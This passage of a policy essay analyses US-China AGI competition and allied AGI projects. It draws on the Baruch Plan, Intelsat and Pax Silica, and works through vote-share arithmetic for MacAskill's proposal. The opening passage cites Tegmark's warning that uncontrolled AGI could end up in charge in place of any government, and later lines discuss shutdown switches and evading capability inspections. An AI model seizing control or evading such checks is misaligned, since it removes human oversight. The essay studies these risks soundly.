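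In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethics or politics. His main reason is that companies are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so an American victory would put the AI in charge rather than the United States. He proposes that the United States and China, each out of self-interest, stop their own companies from building AI they could not control, and then work together to stop other countries.

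Supporters of a lead could accept Tegmark's warning and reply that the lead provides the time for work on control. This holds only if the work can be finished before the lead runs out. Amodei thinks a year or two would help a great deal, while Lifland doubts it would be enough. Neither optimists nor pessimists can show how long the work will take.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States has tried negotiating from a monopoly before. On 14 June 1946, less than a year after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made material for bombs, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control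 was working. Baruch also insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, then discuss inspection. It also refused to give up its veto. At the end of December, the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go further without Soviet agreement.

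The order of the steps created a commitment problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more, and the American government might then have found reasons to keep them. The United States feared that after it destroyed its bombs, the Soviet Union would secretly build some. Neither government offered the other a safeguard against a broken promise.

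The veto also mattered to the Soviet Union, because it expected to be outvoted in the authority. Historians disagree about whether better terms would have helped. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb, and he may never have intended to stop. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. That lead was twice as long as the one Aschenbrenner wants, and it did not bring a settlement.

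Defenders of the strategy can answer that this lead was never decisive. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, and it did not use them to force an agreement. A two-year lead in superintelligence might leave China with much less choice, but then China would also have more reason than Stalin had in 1946 to act before the lead was complete.

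### Arms control in the 1980s

A later case seems to favour building up first. In 1979, NATO decided to place 572 American missiles in Western Europe in response to new Soviet ones, while offering to negotiate limits on both. The first American missiles arrived in 1983, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. It returned in 1985, and in 1987 it and the United States agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

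Those who credit the build-up say the Soviet Union gave up more missiles because it could not win the competition. Others give more credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to cut military spending and saw less danger from the West than his predecessors. Under an earlier leader, the Soviet Union had responded to the same build-up by walking out of talks. Both accounts may be partly true, since American pressure could have strengthened Gorbachev's case for reform.

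The 1980s are an imperfect precedent for the entente. NATO made its offer when it announced its missiles, rather than after it had won. Each superpower also kept more than 20,000 nuclear warheads, so neither had to rely on the other's goodwill to survive. Aschenbrenner likewise thinks arms control was stable because neither side could gain a decisive advantage by cheating, and that agreements on AI would lack this protection.

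Chinese officials and advisers may also draw a different lesson from the Cold War. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how the superpowers had slowly built nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." An offer is unlikely to reassure China if it thinks the last rival to accept one collapsed within a few years.

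### Would an equal rival concede anything?

Defenders of the strategy reply that their critics have no better way to get an agreement. They argue that a rival who has caught up, or expects to soon, has little reason to stop, so if the American lead disappeared, China might try to win rather than negotiate. On 8 September 2026, Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

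The bargaining example supports only part of this reply. Before the allies build their lead, any settlement that gives the rival a share between 0.3 and 0.5 leaves both sides better off than fighting. If each side had a 0.5 chance of winning, any share between 0.4 and 0.6 would leave both better off. A lead therefore gets the allies better terms, but both sides can gain from a settlement even if neither has a lead. The defenders' argument is stronger on enforcement, which is the harder problem in a close race because a small breach could be enough to win.

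An equal rival might also agree to limits because it fears AI itself. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that an out-of-control AI could threaten the Chinese Communist Party's rule, and that the party probably sees American companies as the likeliest source of such an AI. The party would have a selfish reason to want both countries to slow down. This is the think tank's reading, and China has not offered to stop.

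A very large lead could make a deal harder to reach. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued for collaboration in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, responding to Amodei's earlier call to stay ahead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they say that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They think the United States should be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. If they are right about China, the allies would do better to make their offer while China could still hope to catch up.

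### Making a later offer credible

The allies could publish their terms before they had the lead. A treaty could state China's share of the benefits, the military uses of AI the allies would give up, and the level of capability at which these promises would take effect. Fixing that level in advance would stop the leader from waiting indefinitely for a better moment. The Center for American Progress suggests a modest start, in which the two governments define the "genuine security threat" that would require them to slow down. The phrase comes from a post by China's state broadcaster, which wanted the United States to distinguish such threats from ordinary technological competition.

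Written terms would do little good if China could not tell whether the allies were keeping them. The same post called for American rules to apply equally to American companies and for third parties to audit them. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do some of this auditing, since they would see how companies train models as well as the finished products. But Beijing might not trust evaluators whom American companies had chosen. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes that a body representing more than one coalition have the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems, with independent assessors working alongside the United Nations.

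Inspectors can report a broken promise but cannot make a dominant leader keep it. To enforce the promise, China would need assets that the allies could not take back. In the bargaining example, the allies will later concede 0.2 at most, so the rival would need to hold something worth at least 0.1 that the allies could not win back by fighting. If the rival expected no concession, it would need to hold the full 0.3. Chips already in China would count. A shutdown switch like the ones MacAskill would give founding members would also count, if the allies could not bypass it.

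The allies could also limit how weak the rival becomes. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find hidden submarines and destroy a country's nuclear weapons before that country could use them. If the allies gave up the systems needed for such an attack, and inspectors could confirm it, China would keep its deterrent. If this kept the rival's later chance of winning at 0.2 instead of 0.1, fighting would be worth 0.7 to the allies. They would then have reason to concede up to 0.3, which is as much as the rival could get by acting today.

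## Where to draw the line around allies

The founders of an allied project would have to decide which governments count as allies before they could give members votes, models or shutdown switches. Belfield and MacAskill both start from friends of the United States, but their lists differ. Belfield includes Taiwan and France, which MacAskill leaves off his list of founders, and MacAskill includes Germany and New Zealand, which Belfield does not name.

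### Six tests and eight hard cases

The founders could require a member to be a democracy, to have a defence treaty with the United States, or to belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They could also consider whether a country controls a supply the project needs, brings money or energy, or can protect secrets. MacAskill combines two of these tests, choosing the Five Eyes because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, and the chip suppliers because they have hard power over AI development.

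The table applies the tests to eight governments, none of which belongs to the Five Eyes. The democracy scores are out of 100 and cover 2024. They come from the 2025 edition of *Freedom in the World*, by the American organisation Freedom House. The columns on supply, money and secrets are rough judgements. The last column refers to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains.

| Country | Democracy | US defence treaty | Supply the project needs | Money or energy | Main worry about secrets | Pax Silica |
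|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Free (94) | None since 1980 | Most advanced chips | Some money | Chinese spies | Observer |
| India | Partly Free (63) | None | Engineers, but no scarce part | Some energy | Military ties with Russia | Member |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Not Free (18) | None | None | Both | Business ties with China | Member |
| Saudi Arabia | Not Free (9) | A 2025 agreement, not a ratified treaty | None | Both | Business ties with China | Outside |
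| Singapore | Partly Free (48) | None | Some chip manufacturing | Money | Chips passed on to China | Member |
| Israel | Free (73) | None | Chip design and inspection tools | Little | Past spying on the United States | Member |
| Hungary | Partly Free (65) | NATO | None | Little | Ties with Russia | Through the EU |
| Turkey | Not Free (33) | NATO | None | Little | Russian weapons | Outside |

No country in the table passes every test. If members had to be rated Free, only Taiwan and Israel would qualify. If they needed a defence treaty, only Hungary and Turkey would, and the project would lose Taiwan, which makes its chips. A test of money and energy would favour the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the two least free countries.

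Small differences in score can also decide who gets in. Israel scores only eight points above Hungary, and Hungary's score predates its April 2026 election. A defence treaty does not guarantee that an ally will protect American technology, since the United States removed Turkey, a NATO member since 1952, from the F-35 programme. Admitting only Five Eyes members is safer but excludes Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

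The ability to protect secrets is the test most directly relevant to theft, but it is hard to judge from outside because governments rarely publicise their failures. A candidate can also do more to pass this test than any other. To host a data centre, the UAE can change suppliers and accept American guards, but it will not become a democracy. The Abu Dhabi AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

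### Who belongs to Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the existing grouping closest to an allied AGI project, although it does not develop AI. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). Asia Times reported that the Netherlands and the UAE took part in the summit without signing, that Taiwan was a special guest and that India was absent.

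Qatar became the eighth signatory of Pax Silica on 12 January 2026, according to MeriTalk, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 by August. By late 2026 the reported total was 27, counting the European Union as one. Members include Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan, all of which Freedom House rates Not Free. Kazakhstan also helped found WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation. Canada is only an observer and New Zealand has not joined, although both are democracies and belong to the Five Eyes.

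The *Pax Silica Declaration* refers to "trusted partners" and to suppliers committed to fair market practices, but does not mention democracy. It encourages joint work on many parts of the AI supply chain, including frontier models, but does not commit anyone to build one. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described the declaration as non-binding.

On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the State Department's account of what they agreed to protect:

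- sensitive technologies, including software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities, whose theft could give a hostile state a military, intelligence or economic advantage
- critical infrastructure, including ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms

The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of their national rules and proposed five working groups on innovation policy, the use of AI in major industries, supply chains, secure hubs, and security and resilience. But they created no common list of controlled technologies and set no binding limits on exports to China, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) adds that any specific measures will depend on the participants' later decisions.

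Freedom House rates six of the ten signatories Free, two Partly Free and two, Qatar and the UAE, Not Free. Qatar and the UAE make no advanced chips, but they have large investment funds and plenty of energy. Washington has thus given more weight to supply and capital than to the type of government when choosing partners for AI supply chains. NATO's founders made a similar choice in 1949, when they admitted Portugal, a dictatorship whose Azores islands had valuable air bases.

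Pax Silica is weaker evidence about whom the United States would admit to an AGI project, because its members risk little by letting others in. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative, said at the Hudson Institute that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default". A country can help with that by buying them. The United States also does not fully trust every member. The day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the United States issued the chip rule that treats Singapore as a likely route to China.

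The initiative also has little money. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that sum Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would be at most 0.25 percent of what Belfield expects a leading data centre to cost in 2030.

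China's foreign ministry said in response to the declaration that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed circles. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the group "an exclusive small circle". Because the group includes Gulf monarchies, the complaint about ideology is hard to defend. The complaint about exclusion is stronger, and it would still apply if the group admitted more non-democracies but not China.

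The European Commission signed the original declaration on behalf of the EU in June 2026 (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), so Hungary is covered without having signed separately. If the EU had a seat in an AGI project, the project's founders would have to decide whether to share its secrets with all 27 EU governments or only with the Commission and a few national experts.

### Taiwan

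TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, so judged by what it could supply, Taiwan is the most important ally the United States could recruit. But Beijing opposes Taiwan joining organisations made up of states. Forethought's plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding members to make China more likely to join, and would let Taiwan apply later.

Leaving Taiwan out makes sense only if China might join. Otherwise, the project would give up a treaty claim on its most important supplier and get very little in return. Admitting Taiwan could still be dangerous, because Beijing might think that a Taiwan with a share in AGI would soon be impossible to take by force. Beijing would then have a reason to act before the project finished, which is the commitment problem that Fearon described.

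If Taiwan were a tenth founder under MacAskill's plan, China could also capture Taiwan's piece of the encrypted weights and its shutdown switch by invading. The piece alone would not unlock the model, because seven of the ten founders would have to agree to decrypt the weights, but the switch might let China turn off the data centres.

Trade diplomats avoided the question of Taiwan's status by admitting it to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" in January 2002, a month after China joined. MacAskill's draft similarly lets "economic areas" become non-founding members. It also invites companies worth more than $1 trillion, a group that includes TSMC. TSMC could buy a stake even if Taiwan's government stayed out, though companies would have no votes.

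The project could buy Taiwan's chips without offering membership to anyone. American companies already do this, and it would provoke Beijing least. But Taiwan would then bear much of the danger of a race with no say in it. It would have good reason to ask for a security guarantee in return, and it has had no treaty commitment from the United States since 1980. Taiwan would do better to ask early, because its bargaining power will shrink as TSMC opens more factories in Arizona.

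### When a member changes

A country that passes the democracy test when it joins may fail it later. Freedom House rated Hungary Free when it entered NATO in 1999 and the EU in 2004, but has rated it Partly Free since 2019. NATO's treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, and Greece remained in the alliance under military rule from 1967 to 1974. The EU can suspend a government's votes for breaching its values, but only if all the other members first agree that the breach has happened.

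Suppose each member of an AGI project has a 1 percent chance each year of ceasing to be a democracy, independently of the others. With nine members, the chance that at least one does so within three years is 24 percent. With 27 members, the chance is 56 percent over three years and 93 percent over ten. A project that expects to finish quickly can rely more on a test at entry than one that might last for decades.

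A treaty could suspend the votes of any member whose score on an agreed index stayed below a set level for two years. This rule would be faster than waiting for every other government to agree, but members might then pressure the people who compile the index. The rule would also be very hard to use against the United States, which would host half of the data centres under MacAskill's plan and all of them under Belfield's. Freedom House gave the United States 84 points in its 2025 edition, ten fewer than in 2010.

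The partners might also stop trusting the United States even if it remained a democracy. In January 2026, Donald Trump threatened tariffs on European allies that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland. In June, his administration cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's best models. 观察者网 reported that some EU members worry the San Francisco Declaration is too broad and could limit their freedom to set their own technology rules. None of these governments has left Pax Silica, but leaving a non-binding declaration would gain them little. Partners spending money on an alternative would be a better sign of distrust.

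### Middle powers without the United States

Some people want middle powers, meaning rich or influential countries other than the United States and China, to develop advanced AI together. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a European "CERN for AI". At Davos in January 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers".

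MacAskill discusses an "Airbus for AGI" mainly as a way for American allies to gain bargaining power. They could threaten to build their own AGI, withhold chipmaking machines from the United States, or buy as many chips as possible and use them only in an international project. He suggests the allies form a coalition before negotiating with Washington. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely today but thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close.

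Airbus shows that catching up can take decades. France and Germany set it up in 1970, and 2003 was the first year it delivered more airliners than Boeing. Its first airliner used American engines. A middle-power AGI project would similarly depend on American chip designs, and the US government could restrict their export. The partners could respond by restricting exports of ASML's machines, Japanese materials or South Korean memory chips. Each side could then stop the other from expanding, but the United States would already have far more chips.

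Money is a smaller but still large obstacle. MacAskill expects the biggest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea together produce about $24 trillion a year, so one such run would cost about 4 percent of their annual output. They could afford it in an emergency, but their governments would find it much harder to justify for a project that started without a frontier developer and might finish second.

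A middle-power project could also make the race worse. One threat MacAskill lists for the allies to make is that they will cut corners on safety to catch up, or sell their model weights to China. If Washington ignored the threat, they would have to back down or become another careless competitor. Threatening to withhold supplies is safer, because carrying out the threat would slow American development instead of adding another developer.

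### The cost of one more member

Each new member can bring chips, money, researchers or public support, but it also gives spies another way in. If each member had a 5 percent annual chance of leaking something important, the annual chance of at least one leak would be 37 percent for a project with nine members and 75 percent for one with 27. In practice the risk depends on what each member can see, and a government that only sells the project electricity need not see any training methods.

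Founders could compare a candidate country's contribution with the damage it might do. Suppose a serious leak would shorten the project's lead by six months, and admitting the country would raise the chance of one by ten percentage points. Admitting it would then shorten the lead by 18 days on average. A country that paid for a large new cluster might add more than that to the lead. Goodwill alone could do so only if it kept other countries from helping a rival.

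New members would also want something in return. Gulf states that paid for data centres would probably want some of them at home, and India might want its engineers to work on the models. Under MacAskill's plan, the eight founders other than the United States would together hold 15 percent of the equity, while later members and companies could buy up to 23 percent. Votes are allocated by equity, and later members would not have to be democracies. If authoritarian governments bought most of that 23 percent, they could outvote the eight democracies that were supposed to restrain the United States.

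## Tiered membership and later accession

The founders of an allied project could give members different rights, so that an inner tier sees the research while an outer tier only uses the models. They could also begin with a few allies and let other countries, including China, join later on terms fixed in advance. Either design could keep some of the security of an allied project and still give China a reason to cooperate, if China thinks limited or delayed membership is worth having.

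### Tiers in the F-35 programme

In the F-35 fighter programme, Belfield's model for an allied project, partners that paid more got a higher tier and better access. Britain contributed about $2 billion to development and was the only partner in the top tier. Italy and the Netherlands were in the second tier. Turkey joined the third tier in 2002 for $175 million and planned to buy about 100 aircraft.

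Turkey bought the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, and the United States feared that Russia could use it to learn how to detect the F-35. The first S-400 parts arrived on 12 July 2019, and five days later the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the F-35 programme. The jets already built for Turkey were still in the United States, so Turkey never got them. But Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the F-35, and American officials expected to spend at least $500 million on moving that work elsewhere.

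The United States could remove Turkey from the F-35 program quickly because it controlled the finished aircraft, but removing it was expensive because Turkey was a supplier. In an AGI project, China would be easiest to remove if it only paid for and used the models, but it would then have little power to prevent an unfair removal. Assigning tiers by payment would work poorly because China could afford the top one. The founders could let members buy a share of the profits but base access to research on security.

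### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" is the most detailed plan for later accession. Its nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invite other countries, including China, to join.

Countries could be members, non-members in good standing, or outsiders. Members would invest money, share the profits, vote and be able to buy frontier chips. They would need the project's approval for any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and would have to let inspectors check that the model could not automate much AI research.

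To be in good standing, a country would have to refrain from cyberattacks and other aggression against members and show that it had not attempted such a run without permission. In return it would get cheap but restricted use of the project's models, trade in AI products, a small share of the equity, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The project would exclude all other countries from AI-related trade.

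China could meet the training condition fairly easily at first. The limit is at least 190 times the computation Epoch AI estimated for Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025, so Chinese companies could keep improving their models for some time before the country lost its good standing. But the project could lower the limit at any time, and China would have no vote unless it joined.

### What a Chinese seat would be worth

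The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, the other founders together 15 percent, and countries in good standing together 10 percent, leaving 23 percent for sale. Shareholders would vote in proportion to their equity, except that companies and individuals could not vote.

The United States could make most decisions alone, but major ones, such as changing the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders. The table shows how the votes might divide if China or private companies bought the whole 23 percent. The second and third rows are interpretations, because MacAskill doesn't say whether the project would exclude non-voting shares from the vote total or whether non-members could vote their reserved shares.

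| Situation | United States | Other founders | China | Countries in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China buys 23 percent and all shares vote | 52% | 15% | 23% | 10% |
| Companies buy 23 percent and the project recounts | 67.5% | 19.5% | 0% | 13% |
| China buys 23 percent and only members vote | 57.8% | 16.7% | 25.6% | 0% |

In the first row, the founders have 67 percent, just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else. China could not block it even if every country in good standing voted with it, because together they would have 33 percent and blocking takes slightly more than a third.

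The founders' margin is so thin that a single defector could change the result. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, each would hold about 1.9 percent. If one of them opposed a decision, the remaining founders would have 65.1 percent, and China could block it with the help of nearly all the countries in good standing. If three opposed it, China would need only about half of the reserved votes. If four founders objected, the decision would fail regardless of China's vote because it would not have the six consents it needs.

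In the third row, China could pay for nearly a quarter of the project, but its votes would never change a decision. China and three dissenting founders would have 31.8 percent of the votes, too little to block, and four dissenting founders could block without China.

In the second row, the United States alone would have more than two-thirds of the votes. Its only restraint would be the main proposal's requirement that five other founders agree, which MacAskill's draft treaty omits. If governments adopted the draft as written and counted votes this way, the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

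Joining would bring China more money than power. If China stayed outside in good standing, it would get about 1 percent of the equity without investing, because half of the reserved shares are allocated by population and China has nearly a fifth of the people outside the founding countries. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit, that share would earn about $10 billion. A 23 percent stake would earn $230 billion, but China would have to invest in proportion. Membership would also let China buy the frontier chips that American export controls now block, which may be its best reason to join.

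### How the original Intelsat treated its rivals

MacAskill took the name and much of the design from the original Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the United States started Intelsat with a small group of countries. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to build the system with other countries. The United States avoided negotiating through the United Nations, partly because it feared the Soviet Union would cause delays. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

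Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States about 61 percent. Its share could not fall below 50.5 percent, no matter how many countries joined later. The most important decisions needed another 12.5 percent beyond the US share, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. The allies accepted these terms because the agreement was temporary and provided for a renegotiation, and they expected their technology to have improved by then.

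The Soviet Union refused a 1964 invitation to join Intelsat. The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), a secret memorandum since declassified, lists three main Soviet objections. First, votes depended on investment and use, so the Soviet Union would have had only 0.5 percent of them. Second, Intelsat aimed to be the world's single commercial system, which Moscow took as hostility to its own satellites. Third, members had to belong to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a requirement that excluded China, North Korea, North Vietnam and East Germany.

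In 1967 the Soviet Union proposed a rival to Intelsat called Intersputnik, in which every country would have one vote. It presented the plan to the United Nations in August 1968, just as it was invading Czechoslovakia, one of the plan's sponsors. Nine communist countries signed the final agreement in November 1971. The CIA expected the equality to be mostly symbolic, because only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites. By May 1972 Intelsat had 83 members and seven working satellites, while Intersputnik was still testing a prototype.

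Intelsat's members had meanwhile renegotiated their agreement. According to The American Presidency Project, 73 of the 79 member states approved the new text and none opposed it. The new *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), published in the United Nations Treaty Series, took effect in February 1973. It limited any one country to 40 percent of the votes on the board, gave every government one vote in an assembly, and let members set up separate systems after consulting the others.

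These terms answered some of the Soviet objections, but Moscow still signed the Intersputnik agreement three months after the new treaty opened for signature. It did begin to use Intelsat's satellites, building a ground station for them under a revised agreement on the Moscow–Washington hotline, without having to deal formally with the organisation. In 1985 it discussed membership but signed only a memorandum on using the network, as *Soviet Space Cooperation with Intelsat* recounts. It was still not a member in 1989, and joined only in the early 1990s, around the time the Soviet Union collapsed.

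China joined much sooner, on 16 August 1977. Taiwan's government, a member under the name Republic of China, had withdrawn eight months earlier. The timing supports MacAskill's decision to leave Taiwan out of the founding group. But Mao Zedong had died in September 1976, and his successors were more open to foreign technology, so Taiwan's departure may only partly explain why China joined.

Intelsat shows that a country with an alternative can refuse a minor role for decades, while one that needs the service may accept it. The Soviet Union lost little by staying out because it had its own satellites and little international traffic. China now has its own AI companies, so its position is closer to the Soviet Union's than to its own when it joined Intelsat in 1977. Joining didn't stop China from developing satellites, and it put its first communications satellite into orbit in 1984. Intelsat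 could tolerate that, but an AGI project that let members keep their frontier programmes would not end the race to build AGI.

An AGI project also has less time to wait for countries to join. China joined 13 years after the interim agreement, and Moscow took more than 25 years. If AGI arrives within a few years, an invitation that takes that long to accept will not affect the race.

The promise to renegotiate is also harder to copy. In the 1960s everyone expected the American advantage to shrink. MacAskill's draft sets the deadline for permanent terms at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. By then AGI might have made the United States so strong that it had no reason to give anything up. The other members would have more bargaining power if renegotiation began before AGI, when models reached an agreed level of ability.

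### Foreign shareholders instead of member states

Bostrom's open global investment model would give China a financial stake without a treaty by letting it and its citizens buy shares in the companies building AGI, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Wealthy and powerful people in China would then profit if an American project succeeded, and might be less willing to sabotage it.

The company could separate profits from votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A, while the other classes might go only to founders or to citizens of countries that accept common AI rules. Suppose 99 percent of the shares are Class A and 1 percent are Class C. If Chinese investors owned 20 percent of the company's shares, all of them Class A, they would get 20 percent of the profits but only 1.8 percent of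 the votes.

Chinese shareholders would learn much less than Chinese engineers in a joint laboratory, since owning shares gives no access to training methods. The shareholders could also leave by selling their shares, without taking any technology with them. This would be simpler than leaving under any treaty, although the US government could block the sale or freeze the proceeds.

Bostrom suggests guarding against a US seizure of the company by putting data centres in several countries and protecting investors through treaties. Several foreign governments could also hold electronic keys, so that the data centres would stop if a large group of these governments withheld permission, but no single government could stop the project alone.

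However, Bostrom concedes that rivals might build their own AGI even if they trusted the United States to respect their shares. The American government could let China collect its dividends but forbid the company to sell it the most capable models, which would leave China richer but still militarily dependent. He thinks share ownership might make a rival's programme smaller or less urgent, but might persuade the rival to stop only in unusual circumstances, such as overwhelming evidence that racing was likely to end in catastrophe. He also admits that China might close its own projects more readily for a body run by governments than for an American company.

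### Restricting only the most dangerous work

A project could also make its inner tier smaller by controlling fewer kinds of AI. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill criticises earlier plans, including his own, for overlooking how useful some kinds of AI would be in managing the risks. He would mainly restrict AI that can do AI research, because it could set off very rapid progress that nobody could control. Governments and companies could keep developing other systems, and he would speed up work on AI that helps people forecast events or reason about ethics.

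This would greatly reduce what China has to give up to join. Its companies could keep selling AI for factories, hospitals and offices, and would give up only systems that could replace their own researchers. The United States would also have less reason to fear know-how transfer, because most Chinese engineers would never need to enter the project.

The two kinds of AI are hard to separate. A model that is good at programming and mathematics will probably be useful for AI research too, and a company could pass a test with one version and then train it further in secret. Inspectors would have to keep monitoring how companies used their models. The overview of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says MacAskill is uncertain whether such limits are technically feasible. If they are not, the project would have to go back to limiting all large training runs.

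### What a credible open door needs

An invitation will not influence China if the founders can keep changing the conditions for joining. China would need to know those conditions before it gave anything up, have someone other than its rivals judge whether it had met them, gain real influence by joining, and be able to leave. The 1971 Intelsat treaty did better on most of these points than MacAskill's draft.

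| What a new member needs | Intelsat, 1971 | Intelsat for AGI, draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Published conditions | Any ITU member could join | Any country that invests and obeys the rules, unless members exclude it |
| Impartial judge | Arbitration of legal disputes | None; members decide |
| Real vote | One vote in the assembly, and no country above 40 percent on the board | 52 percent for the United States |
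| Way to leave | Three months' notice | No procedure |

The founders could publish membership conditions that inspectors can verify, such as a register of large data centres and a limit on training runs. They could also promise not to change the terms for a country for, say, two years after it applies. Otherwise China could close a programme to meet the limit and then find that the founders had tightened it. If improved training methods required a tighter limit sooner, the project could give applicants time to comply without losing their benefits.

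Under MacAskill's plan, members vote on whether to exclude an applicant and whether an outsider is in good standing. A government that wanted to keep China out for commercial reasons could claim that China had broken a rule. The project could instead leave these decisions to a panel of three judges, one chosen by China, one by the founders and one acceptable to both. China's benefits would continue until the panel ruled, except in an emergency. The panel could not force Washington to deliver chips, but a ruling against the United States would make it harder for Washington to present a broken promise as enforcement of the rules.

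Intelsat's treaty limited a country to 40 percent of the vote and divided any excess equally among the other board members. Suppose the project adopted this rule and China bought the whole 23 percent. The 12 points above the American limit would go in equal shares to China and the eight smaller founders. The founders would then have 65.7 percent, just short of the two-thirds they needed for major decisions. China and the countries in good standing would have 34.3 percent and could block those decisions if they all voted together. The United States would also lose its power to make ordinary decisions alone, so it would probably refuse.

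A narrower change might be easier to accept. Members could require four-fifths of the votes for a few decisions, such as using the project's models against a member or changing the rules for entry. China could block these decisions with more than 20 percent of the votes, while the United States kept control of daily work. The founders would have to guarantee China enough shares, because companies and other governments could otherwise buy them first.

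**Leaving.** At Intelsat, a government that gave notice lost its votes immediately and left after three months. An AGI project could also cut off a departing member's access to research on the day it gave notice, return part of its investment, and keep inspecting its data centres for an agreed period. A government might never join if it feared being trapped, but if leaving were too easy, it might join to learn and then leave.

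### Would Beijing accept a junior place?

China has accepted a small share of the votes in an international institution before. It has about 6 percent of the votes at the International Monetary Fund, where the United States has about 16 percent, enough to veto the biggest decisions. China also accepted demanding terms to enter the World Trade Organization in 2001, after 15 years of negotiations. In both cases it gained something it could not easily create for itself, such as more secure access to the markets of nearly every large economy.

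China has also founded its own institutions while remaining a junior member of existing ones. It proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016 and gives China more than a quarter of the votes and a veto over major decisions, but it stayed in the World Bank and the IMF. In AI, it has already founded its own organisation, WAICO. China might therefore join an American-led project and keep its own frontier programme, unless inspectors could prevent this.

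The benefit-sharing example, in which winning is worth 100, allows a rough test of whether the money on offer would persuade China to join. In that example, China's own programme was worth 25, or 10 if China feared that half of all victories would end in disaster. A 23 percent stake in the joint project would be worth at most 23, before China paid for the shares. Without the fear of disaster, China would therefore refuse even if it fully trusted the United States. With that fear, the stake would be enough if China saw at least a 44 percent chance of receiving it and paid nothing for the shares. The free 1 percent for countries in good standing would not be enough in either case.

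Beijing would probably refuse the seat in the current draft, because it would have to give up a great deal for almost no power. It would accept good standing more easily while the training limit was far above what Chinese companies needed, but a limit that high would do little to slow them. Beijing would face a real choice only when the limit began to stop Chinese training runs. The founders would have to offer it the chips and a veto over hostile uses before then, while it still had a programme to give up.
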